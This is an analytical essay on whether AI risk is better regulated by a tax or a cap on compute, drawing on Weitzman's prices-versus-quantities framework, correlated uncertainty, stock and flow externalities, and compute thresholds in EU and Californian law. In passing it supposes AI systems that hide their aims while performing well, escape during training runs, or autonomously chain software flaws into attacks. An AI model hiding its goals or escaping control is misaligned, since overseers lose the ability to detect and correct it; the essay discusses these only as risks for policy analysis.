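A smooth average can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a dangerous ability depends on one particular task, it could appear between one model and the next without changing the overall trend.

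Cybersecurity may have provided an example in 2026, when a new model improved much more in cyber capability than in general ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a "significant jump in cyber capabilities" and places it above the company's "Critical" threshold. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch's index of general ability, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, a gap equal to three or four months of progress at the recent rate.

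This is weaker evidence of a jump than it looks. OpenAI set the Critical threshold itself, and a model can cross a threshold by improving gradually. A move from 78.5 to 100 per cent could also be part of a steady rise, and Astra succeeded only 42.4 per cent of the time on a harder test, ExploitGym. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cyber line*, reports a more telling statement from OpenAI, that Astra was the first model to find flaws in real software and chain them into an attack on its own. This matters because attackers who can't do this themselves would otherwise have to hire someone who can.

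Even a perfectly steady trend leaves a regulator unsure how capable the next model will be. Epoch AI's trend line is at 169 for early December 2026, but its 90 per cent prediction interval for the next frontier model runs from 165 to 175, a range equal to about eight months of progress.

Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, while older models' results changed less. A regulator's readings would therefore be least reliable for frontier models, where it most needs to know how close the threshold is.

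### When AI does the research

Automating AI research could turn a gradual rise in capabilities into a sudden one. Suppose AI systems take a year to double in capability, and the better systems then do the research for the next doubling. If each doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, any number of doublings will fit within 40 months. If each takes 20 per cent longer, because the easy ideas have been used up, progress slows down even with machines doing the research. The outcome depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and a small change in that balance could turn manageable progress into explosive growth.

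A runaway process of this kind would look like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. METR tested one on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. A year later, Epoch AI included a hyperbola among the eight curves it tested, and two straight lines fitted better on the three measures that had sped up. But several accelerating curves came close on individual measures, so we can't tell from the data how fast progress is growing. The data also come from a period when people still did much of the research. *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) mentions that a METR researcher published a model of when AI research and development would be almost fully automated.

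felipecalerof suggests watching for the feedback directly, by measuring how much AI raises researchers' productivity and what share of a company's compute goes to AI systems doing its own research. Feedback through better chips should be easier to catch than feedback through better software, because factories take longer to build.

### From capability to harm

Damage depends on what people and AI systems do with a capability, so harm and capability can rise at quite different rates. If an attack has ten steps that must all work, and AI raises the chance of success at each step from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance that the attack succeeds rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent. At 99 per cent a step, it reaches 90 per cent. Steady improvement in skill then leads to a steep rise in harm. Building a biological weapon may be like this, since one failed step can ruin the rest. But some of those steps require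 equipment and laboratory practice, and if AI advice can't improve the hardest of them, that step limits the attack's chance of success.

A jump in capability can also do little harm for a while if few people have access to it. Linford reports that OpenAI gave only selected partners access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Most potential attackers therefore couldn't use them. Restricting access helps less against loss of control, which could begin inside the company, or against theft of the model.

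Test scores can also overstate practical effects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. An attack also involves practical obstacles that a simplified test leaves out, though an attacker who can try many times may not need an employee's reliability.

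### Why damage might be smooth after all

Most kinds of misuse don't have a single threshold. A hospital with old software is vulnerable to a weaker model than a well-defended bank is, and a trained chemist needs less help than a beginner. If thousands of targets and attackers have different thresholds, total harm rises in many small steps. This is close to a smooth curve, where a tax works well, and the early harms give warning of later ones.

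Defences can improve as well. OpenAI points out that Astra's ability to discover unknown flaws can help defenders repair them. If defenders get each new model first and act quickly, the capability needed for a damaging attack rises as models improve. An extra unit of compute might then add little risk, or even reduce it. The same could hold for loss of control if better AI also improved monitoring.

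This argument works well for cyberattacks, at least where someone maintains the software and installs the patches. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a new vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. It also depends on timing, since a defence that arrives six months after an attack is useless if the attack can happen only once.

Loss of control is the hardest case to treat as a gradual rise in harm, because one failure could be enough for disaster. Expected damage may still rise gently, but only because nobody knows where the threshold is. Thousands of small thresholds and one large threshold in an unknown place can produce the same expected damage curve and the same best starting tax. But with small thresholds, a regulator can see harm growing and raise the tax, whereas with one large threshold it may see no harm until the disaster. felipecalerof concludes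 that a complete pause could be right when harm is very sudden and there are no good advance signs of where the danger lies.

Good early warnings would change which instrument to choose as well as how strict it should be. In the example with a loss of 1,000, tests that narrowed the standard deviation from 5 units to 1 would raise the greatest slope from 9.7 to 242. A tax may do nearly as well as a cap, or better, while the danger is distant and its position is a guess, but the case for a cap grows stronger as tests locate the danger more precisely.

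## What if AI becomes more valuable and more dangerous at the same time?

Weitzman's basic formula assumes that surprises about the value of compute are unrelated to surprises about its danger, which is doubtful for AI. A discovery that let a model work for a week without supervision would make it more useful to businesses and to criminals, and would give a system with bad aims more time to pursue them. Companies paying a fixed tax would respond by using more compute, just when restraint had become more valuable.

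### The covariance term

Weitzman's correction for this case adds one term. Let cov be the covariance of the two shocks, which is the average of θη because each shock averages zero. It is positive if compute tends to be more dangerous than expected when it is also more valuable than expected. Only the last step of the earlier derivation changes. The term −θη/b now averages −cov/b instead of zero, so the comparative advantage of prices becomes

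**Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²) − cov/b**

The best tax rate and the best cap are the same as before. Correlation changes only how well the tax performs.

In Weitzman's clean-air version, a firm that faces a price will clean less when cleaning is expensive. If clean air is especially valuable at those times, the firm shouldn't clean less, and a fixed quantity would prevent it from doing so. This might happen on a hot, still summer day. Air conditioning raises the demand for electricity, which makes it costly for power stations to run less, while the still air traps their smoke over the city.

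The earlier case of gentle damage, with b = 1 and d = 0.25, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each shock is either +2 or −2, so both have a standard deviation of 2. The table shows what happens when compute is worth more than expected. When compute is worth less than expected, the changes in compute reverse, and the last row stays the same if the danger reverses too.

| | More valuable and more dangerous | More valuable and less dangerous |
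|---|---|---|
| Best change in compute | none | +3.2 units |
| Change under the tax | +2 units | +2 units |
| Change under the cap | none | none |
| Tax compared with cap | $2.5 million worse | $5.5 million better |

If the shocks are unrelated, both columns are equally likely and the tax does better than the cap by $1.5 million on average. If the shocks move in the same direction 69 per cent of the time, their correlation is 0.375 and the tax and the cap do equally well on average. At 75 per cent, the correlation is 0.5 and the cap does better by $0.5 million on average.

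### How much correlation is enough?

Let β be the extra marginal damage that comes, on average, with each extra dollar of private value (β = cov/σ²). The tax does better only if

β < (b − d)/(2b)

The right-hand side is never more than one half. So if each extra dollar of value brings more than 50 cents of extra harm, a cap does better even when marginal damage is constant. *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* (Stranlund 2015) states more generally that, under correlated uncertainty, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy. A disaster risk that is the same for every unit of compute therefore favours a tax only if a breakthrough doesn't raise the risk from every unit at once.

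The same test works in percentages, because the two lines have the same height at the best amount. If a breakthrough raises both the value and the danger of every unit by 10 per cent, the lines still cross at the same place. A cap is then exactly right, and a tax lets the company expand for no net gain.

Uncertainty about damage dropped out of the basic formula, but correlation also makes it matter again. If the standard deviation of the damage shock were 20 instead of 2, the correlation needed to favour the cap in the example would be less than 0.04. People disagree about the danger of AI far more than they disagree about next year's revenue, so a weak correlation could decide the choice between a tax and a cap. But only danger that moves with the value of compute affects this choice. Adding unrelated doubts raises the standard deviation of the damage estimate and lowers the correlation,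 so the covariance doesn't change.

For two decades, environmental economists generally treated uncertainty about the benefits of pollution control (the harm it avoids) as irrelevant to the choice between a price and a quantity. Stavins (1996) challenged this view in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*. He found that plausible values could reverse the usual recommendation from a price to a quantity, and thought the opposite reversal less likely. In *Environmental Economics*, Stavins (2009) adds that the benefits of control are usually more uncertain than the costs, and that a positive correlation between the two is "not uncommon".

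The asymmetry arises partly because, in the formula, a β above one half favours a cap whatever the slopes, but no negative β is low enough to favour a tax in every case. In the earlier steep case, where d was 3, even a perfect negative correlation between shocks of equal size would only make the tax as good as the cap.

In climate policy, technology that lasts can create a positive correlation between the cost of cutting emissions and the damage they cause. Karp and Traeger point out in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* that a clean innovation makes it cheaper to cut emissions today and also reduces future emissions, which lowers the harm from a ton emitted now. Kang gives the example of a worldwide rise in demand, which makes cutting pollution more expensive for one industry while other industries' emissions make each cut more valuable.

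### A tax that rises with compute

Kaplow and Shavell answered Weitzman by proposing a tax whose rate rises in line with expected damage. In the example, a company under this tax would expand by 1.6 units when compute was worth 2 more than expected, rather than the 2 units it would under a flat tax. If the shocks to AI's value and danger are unrelated, the rising tax beats the cap by $1.6 million and the flat tax by $0.1 million.

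Shrestha (2001), in *The choice of environmental policy instruments under correlated uncertainty*, shows that this advantage can disappear when the shocks are correlated. Depending on the parameters, the best of the three may be the rising tax, the flat tax or the fixed quantity. With the straight lines used here, the ranges are:

| Extra damage per extra dollar of value | Best of the three | In the example |
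|---|---|---|
| β below −d/(2b) | Flat tax | Correlation below −0.125 |
| β between −d/(2b) and ½ | Rising tax | Correlation from −0.125 to 0.5 |
| β above ½ | Cap | Correlation above 0.5 |

The rising tax does badly at high correlations because the regulator based it on the damage expected beforehand. A company's expansion is itself a sign that compute has become more dangerous. A regulator who knew β could also charge for this by giving the rate a slope of (d + bβ)/(1 − β). With a correlation of 0.5, the rate in the example would rise by $1.5 million per unit instead of $0.25 million. The company would expand by 0.8 units, and the policy would beat the cap by $0.4 million. As β approaches 1, the slope increases without limit and the tax turns into a cap.

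Kaplow and Shavell's objection still holds, but only if the regulator knows how value and danger are related. A government that guesses this relationship (β) wrongly may do worse with an elaborate tax schedule than with a simple cap.

### Reasons to expect a positive correlation

The same skill can often be used for good or harm. As a model gets better at finding flaws in software, it becomes more valuable to a company repairing its own code and to a gang breaking into someone else's. Automated AI research may be the strongest case. If AI systems could do the work of good researchers, the compute that runs them would become far more valuable, but they could also start runaway improvement in AI. Competition could add to the danger, since larger rewards give developers more reason to cut testing short.

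Algorithmic progress has a similar effect, because it lets each unit of compute do more. In the graph from the first section, suppose better methods make every unit do the work of 1.2 units, leaving aside the price of compute. At 40 units, one more unit is now worth $62.4 million to the company instead of $60 million, but its marginal damage has risen from $60 million to $81.6 million. The best amount falls to about 33 units. Compared with that amount, the old tax leads to a loss of $100 million because the company expands to nearly 42 units, while the old cap keeps it at 40 and leads to a loss of $64 million. The cap is better, but either rule needs tightening.

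A breakthrough could make the damage line steeper as well as higher. Horan and Shortle (2021), in *The Song Remains Not the Same*, find that correlated uncertainty about the positions and slopes of the lines also affects Weitzman's rule. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough that makes compute worth 6 more than expected, and that otherwise it is worth about 0.67 less. The average deviation is still zero and the variance is still 4. Let d, the slope of the damage line, be 1.6 after a breakthrough and 0.1 without one, so that it still averages 0.25. The basic formula favours the tax by $1.5 million, but even the best tax is now about $0.6 million worse than the cap, although the position of the damage line hasn't changed.

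If compute suddenly became more valuable, the price of permits would rise too. A safety valve, which sells extra permits once their price reaches a ceiling, might therefore open when the danger was greatest.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

Some methods make AI both safer and more profitable. A hospital won't pay much for a model that invents test results, and a company won't let an agent manage its accounts if it sometimes ignores instructions. Training that fixes these faults raises the value of compute and makes accidents less likely. Companies should then expand, and a tax lets them do so. This argument applies better to accidents and loss of control than to misuse, because a model that follows instructions more reliably also does so for criminals, unless it has learned to refuse them.

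Fear of accidents could have a similar effect. After a near miss, customers might cancel contracts and investors might withdraw, so the private value of compute would fall just as people learned that it was more dangerous. Under a tax, companies could then cut back further than a cap would require. But this happens only when people can see the danger. A model that hides its aims and performs well at work will attract customers however dangerous it is.

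Kang describes another way the costs and benefits of cutting pollution can be negatively correlated. If engineers are scarce, those working on cheaper ways to cut emissions aren't working on ways to capture them or limit their harm. Cutting emissions becomes cheap while each cut remains valuable. In AI, the same scarcity probably creates a positive correlation, because the alternative to safety work is often work that makes compute more profitable. A company that moves its best researchers from safety to capabilities may make its AI both more valuable and more dangerous.

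These causes can all operate at once. Suppose advances in capability, c, raise value and danger equally, while advances in safety, s, raise value and reduce danger by the same amount. If c and s are unrelated, then:

θ = c + s

η = c − s

cov = var(c) − var(s)

where var is the variance. The covariance is positive if surprises in capability are larger than surprises in profitable safety. That seems more likely at the frontier, where new abilities can appear between one model and the next. It is less clear for ordinary business software, where reliability may be what limits sales.

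### What would settle the sign?

Nobody appears to have estimated this covariance for AI directly, so the argument rests on examples like these. To estimate it, researchers would need to forecast both value and danger before each new generation of models, then measure how far off each forecast was. Comparing value and danger over time would not be enough, because two rising trends are correlated even if the forecast errors are not.

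Value is easier to measure than danger. A forecaster could compare predicted and actual rental prices for chips, or predicted and actual developer revenue per chip-hour. If a government had a permit market, the permit price would show what one more unit of compute was worth. Under a tax, the amount of compute companies used would provide the same information.

The best evidence of danger would probably come from controlled trials of how much a model helps a novice with a harmful task, and from records of how often its safeguards fail. Researchers would need to test models both with and without those safeguards, because a dangerous ability that outsiders can't reach does less harm. General test scores would be a poor substitute. If programming problems made up much of both a usefulness score and a cyber-danger score, better programming would raise both scores, whether or not actual harm increased.

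Even good measurements would take years to give a clear answer. With a measured correlation of 0.5 across ten generations of models, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, which includes values that favour each of the three instruments in the example. Small incidents also might not show how the chance of a catastrophe had changed.

The same question arises when comparing companies at one moment. Kang considers people who differ in how much they want a good and in how much harm each unit of their consumption does. If those who want the most also do the most harm per unit, the policy with the best worst-case result is a ceiling on each person's consumption. If they do less harm per unit, the best policy by that measure is a flat tax equal to the average harm. Alcohol may fit the first pattern, since 8 per cent of American drinkers account for 51 per cent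 of the drinks and the harm rises disproportionately with consumption.

Frontier developers want the most compute and may create more danger with each unit, which would favour a ceiling. But a large developer with a good safety team could be less dangerous per unit than a small, careless one. If that were generally true, a flat tax would be better by Kang's standard, because a ceiling would restrict the careful company and might leave the careless one alone.

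A regulator that wants protection against the worst case can't assume the covariance is zero just because it doesn't know the sign. Kang's quantity limit remains its best policy unless evidence of a favourable correlation justifies the flat tax. A regulator that cares about average results would instead weigh the possible values of β by their likelihood. In the gentle case, it would choose the tax over the cap if it expected a correlation below 0.375, even if it wasn't sure of the sign.

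## Does AI risk accumulate like carbon dioxide or pass like noise?

Factory noise stops when the machines stop, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so this year's warming depends on many decades of emissions. Economists call noise a flow externality, because its harm depends on current activity, and carbon dioxide a stock externality, because its harm depends on the accumulated total. Many of them think this accumulation settles Weitzman's question for the climate in favour of a tax. If AI risk also accumulates, the same argument might apply to it.

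### Why a large stock favours a price

Newell and Pizer estimate that in 1998 the atmosphere held about 170 billion tons more carbon than before industrialisation, 34 times the 5 billion tons or so from a year's emissions that stayed there. In their model, the harm from one more ton is proportional to this excess, so cutting a year's emissions by a tenth would lower that harm by only about 0.3 per cent. Because the harm per ton is almost the same whatever companies emit this year, a tax set at that level charges them almost exactly the right amount.

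The model has a cost that depends on each year's emissions and a harm that depends on the stock. A fraction w of the stock decays each year, and the regulator discounts future harm at a rate r. In the notation used here, the comparative advantage of setting a price for one year is:

**Δ = σ²(b − dPR)/(2b²)**

The slope d now measures how fast one year's marginal damage rises as the stock grows. The persistence factor P accounts for the later harm from this year's mistake, and the correlation factor R is above 1 if cost surprises last from year to year. If the stock decays completely within the year, both factors are 1 and the formula is the same as Weitzman's.

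If the slope of the damage line doesn't change over time, P = (1 + r)/(1 + r − (1 − w)²). Its size depends heavily on decay:

| Share of the stock that decays each year | P at a 5% discount rate | P at a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 101 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Accumulation has two opposite effects. A lasting stock multiplies the harm from each mistake, which favours a cap, but when the stock is large, one year's emissions barely change marginal damage, which favours a tax. The second effect is far larger for carbon. Newell and Pizer estimated that the marginal cost of cutting emissions was about 180,000 times as steep as marginal damage. Persistence multiplies the damage slope by about 25, so damage would still need to be about 7,300 times steeper for a one-year cap to do as well as a tax. Over ten years, the best tax was worth $11 billion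 more than the best cap and brought nearly five times the cap's total gain.

This result is weaker when surprises last. Suppose a tax leads companies to emit 2 units more or less than expected each year. If the direction is random each year, many of the errors cancel, and the stock will typically be about 6 units off after ten years. If the same surprise persists for all ten years, the stock will be 20 units off. Slow decay and low discounting also favour a cap, as the table shows. A government that cared almost as much about the next century as about this year could prefer a cap even for carbon.

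A threshold matters more if it is close. At a 5 per cent discount rate, a loss 40 years away counts for only 14 per cent of its full size, while a loss two years away counts for 91 per cent. Newell and Pizer therefore suggest that a price now and a quantity limit later may be appropriate if the threshold is distant, but that a quantity limit is needed now if it is imminent. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't rely on the delay that makes a carbon tax attractive.

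Newell and Pizer also found a way to choose an instrument without knowing how steeply damage rises. If damage rises steeply enough to favour a cap on a large stock, it also rises steeply enough to justify deep cuts straight away. They tried 29,196 combinations of assumptions for a rule lasting 20 years. Whenever the best cut was less than about 40 per cent, a price was better, unless the stock was less than 20 times the yearly flow or the slopes of damage and cost were moving apart by more than 10 per cent a year. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have cut global emissions by only about 5 per cent, so they thought its fixed limits were inconsistent with its modest aims. If the stock is below 20 times the flow, this general argument for a price no longer applies, but that alone doesn't make a cap better.

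### Surprises that last

Some early work on stock pollutants assumed that one year's surprise about costs had no bearing on the next year's. Michael Hoel and Larry Karp made this assumption in a 2002 paper that favoured taxes for greenhouse gases. Parsons and Taschini (2011) argue in *Stocks & Shocks* that the case for taxes depends on it.

Suppose companies have a fixed total of emissions to spread over ten years. If cutting emissions is unusually expensive in the first year only, they should emit more that year and less later. Changes in that year's emissions should absorb nine-tenths of the cost shock, and the price should absorb the rest. A steady tax comes close to this. But if the higher cost is permanent, waiting doesn't help, because next year will be just as expensive. Emissions should then stay on their planned path while the price absorbs the whole shock, as happens under a cap.

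Fixing the total in advance favors the cap, so Parsons and Taschini's second model, which weighs costs against damage, is a fairer test. An AI version might run for 40 years, with no decay or discounting and with harm that depends on the total compute used by the end. As before, b is 1, and each unit added to the total raises marginal damage by $0.05 million. If compute turns out in the first year to be worth $3 million a unit more than expected, a company paying a fixed tax uses 3 more units.

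If the surprise lasts one year, the best expansion is 2.95 units, so the tax is almost perfect. If it is permanent, the best expansion is 1 unit a year, because 40 such expansions raise marginal damage by $2 million. The tax then overshoots by 2 units in the first year and a cap falls short by 1, which makes the tax's loss four times as large. The slope to compare with b is now 40 times 0.05, or 2. This is what Parsons and Taschini mean when they say that permanent shocks turn the stock problem back into Weitzman's one-period problem. The long horizon makes the damage line look flat, but a permanent surprise recurs in every year of that horizon.

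Karp and Traeger reach a similar conclusion for a regulator who learns from each period and revises the rule. Because a lasting innovation moves the marginal damage line along with the cost line, a tax is better only if

d/b < 1 − 2φ

where d is the slope of marginal damage with all future harm included, and φ is how far the damage line shifts for each dollar that the private benefit shifts. This is the test from the previous section with φ in place of β, but here the correlation is perfect and follows from the accumulation itself. In the 40-year example, φ is about 0.66, so a cap is better however flat the damage line is.

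The corresponding surprise for AI would be a training method that makes compute permanently more valuable. Companies would then use more compute in every later year, so the dangerous stock would be larger and a unit added today would do more harm. Any direct link between useful and dangerous abilities would add to this effect.

How fast an innovation spreads also matters. If few firms adopt it during the current regulatory period, today's costs hardly change, but everyone learns that future costs will change a lot. The damage line then shifts far more than the cost line, which raises φ. In Karp and Traeger's climate model, a rule lasts five years. In their baseline, a cap is better if firms adopt less than about 30 per cent of an innovation in that time, and they estimate from green technology patents that actual adoption is also about 30 per cent. If damage rises more steeply, a cap is better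 whenever adoption is below 80 per cent. If people discount the future by 0.5 per cent a year simply because it is later, instead of 1.5 per cent, a cap is always better.

This shows that a very flat damage line isn't enough to justify a tax. It doesn't show that caps are generally better for the climate, and Karp and Traeger don't claim that. (In separate work they propose a "smart cap" that would do better than either a tax or an ordinary cap.) Slow adoption probably helps the case for caps less in AI, since a frontier laboratory can use a good method in its next training run. The argument still holds without slow adoption if damage is steep enough, but it requires harm that accumulates, because a lasting surprise about a passing danger doesn't change the harm from today's activity in this way.

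### What accumulates in AI

The first four rows of the table list dangers from AI that build up (stocks), and the last three list dangers that pass (flows).

| Source of danger | Does it fade on its own? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Yes, as they wear out and better ones replace them | Yes, by switching them off |
| Published or stolen model weights | The files don't, though defences may improve | Not once copies have spread |
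| Algorithmic knowledge | Hardly at all | No, unless very few people know it |
| Dependence on AI systems | Not while people keep using them | Slowly and at great expense |
| A training run | Yes, when the run ends | Yes, by stopping it and deleting the model |
| Hours of deployment | Yes, when the system stops | Future use, but not harm already done |
| A risk of disaster each month | Yes, if the month passes safely | Yes, until the disaster happens |

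Chips are the easiest stock to count but in some ways the least like carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for as long as it stays in the air, whereas a chip does nothing until someone runs it. If a government knows where the chips are, it can order their owners to turn them off, and the danger from running them ends that day. Existing chips also quickly become a small share of total computing power. When the total grows to 2.6 times its size in a year, the chips in place at the start make up only 38 per cent of it at the end, even if none has failed. After three years at that pace, they make up 6 per cent.

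Model weights, the numbers set by training that make up a model, are more like carbon dioxide. Anyone with a copy can make another, and nobody can check that a thief has deleted every copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best of these open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. So an ability that a frontier developer keeps behind safeguards today may be freely available next year, and once released it will stay available.

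Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that one such model, GLM 5.3, studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. It did this in an offline test, for about $1,000 each and without human help, but didn't manage the same with Chrome. Publishers could reduce this particular danger by delivering fixes faster, so the harm from a released model may fade even while the model remains available. Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. However, a poll like that would miss an attack on a power company, and three months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

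The risks from released model weights also may not add up as the harms from tons of carbon do. If attackers use the best model they can download, the danger depends almost entirely on that model. A single release can then raise the danger a great deal, whereas a carbon tax works because each additional ton does about the same harm.

Algorithmic knowledge is the most durable of the four. Once researchers know a better way to train models, they can use it on any chips they have, even after a data centre closes. Secrecy helps only until somebody leaves, leaks the method or discovers it independently. Newell and Pizer list research among the stocks that benefit society, and much AI knowledge belongs there too. But a discovery that makes compute permanently more valuable can also add permanently to the danger, and Parsons and Taschini thought the usual case for a tax doesn't hold for lasting surprises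 of this kind.

Dependence would make it harder to withdraw AI after something had gone wrong. A hospital that has let its coders and schedulers go can't switch off its AI systems and carry on as before, and the longer it waits, the fewer people remember how the work was done. Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, and that these agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. People may be able to do without a tool they use every day, but dependence could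 grow quickly if companies stopped training people to do the work themselves.

### Risks that pass

The risk from a training run is a flow if the danger is that the model escapes or causes damage during the run, because stopping the run ends that danger as long as the model hasn't already escaped. But the run also produces weights, which can add to a stock of risk if the developer publishes them or someone steals them. A regulator worried about escape during training would care about which runs are under way, while one worried about theft would care about how many dangerous models exist and how well their owners guard them.

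Deployment is mostly a flow. A fraudster who uses a model for ten hours can do more harm than one who uses it for five, but the model adds no harm after the company closes the account. Although the victims' losses remain, as hearing damage remains after noise stops, an externality is a stock only when past activity affects the harm from current activity.

The same distinction applies to a risk that a developer runs month after month. If operating a system carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 11 per cent over a year to 70 per cent over ten years. The risk in the next month is still 1 per cent, however many months have passed safely. A developer that shuts the system down faces no further risk from it, whereas shutting every power station would leave the existing carbon dioxide in the air. A regulator could therefore set a monthly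 charge that matches the expected harm without any record of earlier months. It would then choose between a tax and a cap by Weitzman's ordinary comparison, using the slope of damage over current activity. The disaster might be permanent, which is a reason to make the rule strict, but the monthly risk would still not be a stock.

In practice, the monthly risk may depend on the stocks. It could rise as more copies of a model run on more chips, or as society comes to rely on systems it can't easily switch off. Whether the climate argument then applies depends on how large those stocks are compared with how much is added to them each year.

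### A stock that grew 4.6 times in a year

Epoch AI's figures allow that comparison for chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The figures differ because Li's measure also counts memory and the links between chips, as Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. A chip that does arithmetic quickly can still run an agent slowly if it has to wait for data.

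If capacity was 1 at the start of the year, it was 4.6 at the end, so the starting stock was only 0.28 times the 3.6 added during the year. Measured by raw computing power, the ratio was about 0.6. For carbon it was 34. Newell and Pizer's general case for a price requires a ratio of at least 20, far above AI's by either measure.

It won't get closer, either, while the industry grows at anything like its present rate. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, all the computing power installed before any given year amounts to only about two-thirds of what that year adds, however long the growth lasts. The stock would reach 20 times the yearly addition only if growth slowed to 5 per cent a year or less. If companies added the same amount of agent capacity every year and never retired any, the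 stock would take about 19 more years to reach that level.

The climate argument for prices therefore doesn't apply to AI capacity. This is an inference, because neither Newell and Pizer nor Epoch AI has applied the condition to AI. It also assumes that the harm depends on how much capacity exists. Nobody has a comparable count for published weights or algorithmic knowledge, but rapid progress suggests that a year's additions to these are large too. Newell and Pizer's other exception could also apply if the slopes of damage and private benefit are moving apart by more than 10 per cent a year, though nobody appears to have measured that.

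A government that wanted to reduce compute by only a tenth could choose a cap without the inconsistency that Newell and Pizer saw in the Kyoto Protocol. It would still need a reason to prefer a cap, such as a steep rise in damage or a tendency for AI to be more dangerous when it is more valuable.

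## What should be taxed or capped: compute, capability or estimated risk?

The graphs so far show AI development in units of compute, on the assumption that the danger depends on compute. A real tax or cap needs a base, the quantity that the regulator measures, and nobody has found one for AI that is both easy to measure and closely tied to the risk of catastrophe.

A tax or cap should be based on something that a regulator can measure, that rises and falls with the danger, that companies can't easily game, and that will still mean the same thing in a few years. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) adds that a company must be able to use less of whatever is taxed, or the tax can't change what it does.

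### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure. A developer estimates it by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about nine and a half months. The developer knows this figure before the run starts, when there is no model to test yet.

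Two laws already use training compute as a threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Californian count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by stopping the first stage of training early and continuing under another name. Crossing either threshold brings extra duties, but neither law caps the size of the model a developer may train.

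The European threshold dates from 2023. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows it still in force in the law as consolidated to 27 July 2026. Enforcement began the following week, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months and that the European Commission hadn't committed to changing it. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025).

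Whether the threshold is too low or too high depends on its purpose. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. To pick out the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. But if an ability is dangerous no matter who has it, the threshold has to fall as developers learn to produce it with less compute. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but more efficient hardware makes large training runs ordinary, which is a reason to raise it.

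The law partly protects against both mistakes. A company whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. So European regulators use compute to choose which models to look at first, and can use capability to decide hard cases. A strict cap on training would not allow for this kind of review unless lawmakers added it.

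### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic progress weakens any limit that a law states in FLOP. Let C be the cap, and let g be the factor by which better methods stretch each unit of compute in a year. After t years:

value of a run at the cap, in FLOP of the original methods = C·g<sup>t</sup>

cap needed to hold capability still = C/g<sup>t</sup>

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give some idea of how large g might be. They estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

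The table shows what happens to a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at that rate and at two slower ones.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Worth after one year | Worth after two years | Monthly cut needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6% |
| 4 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 11% |
| 13 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 19% |

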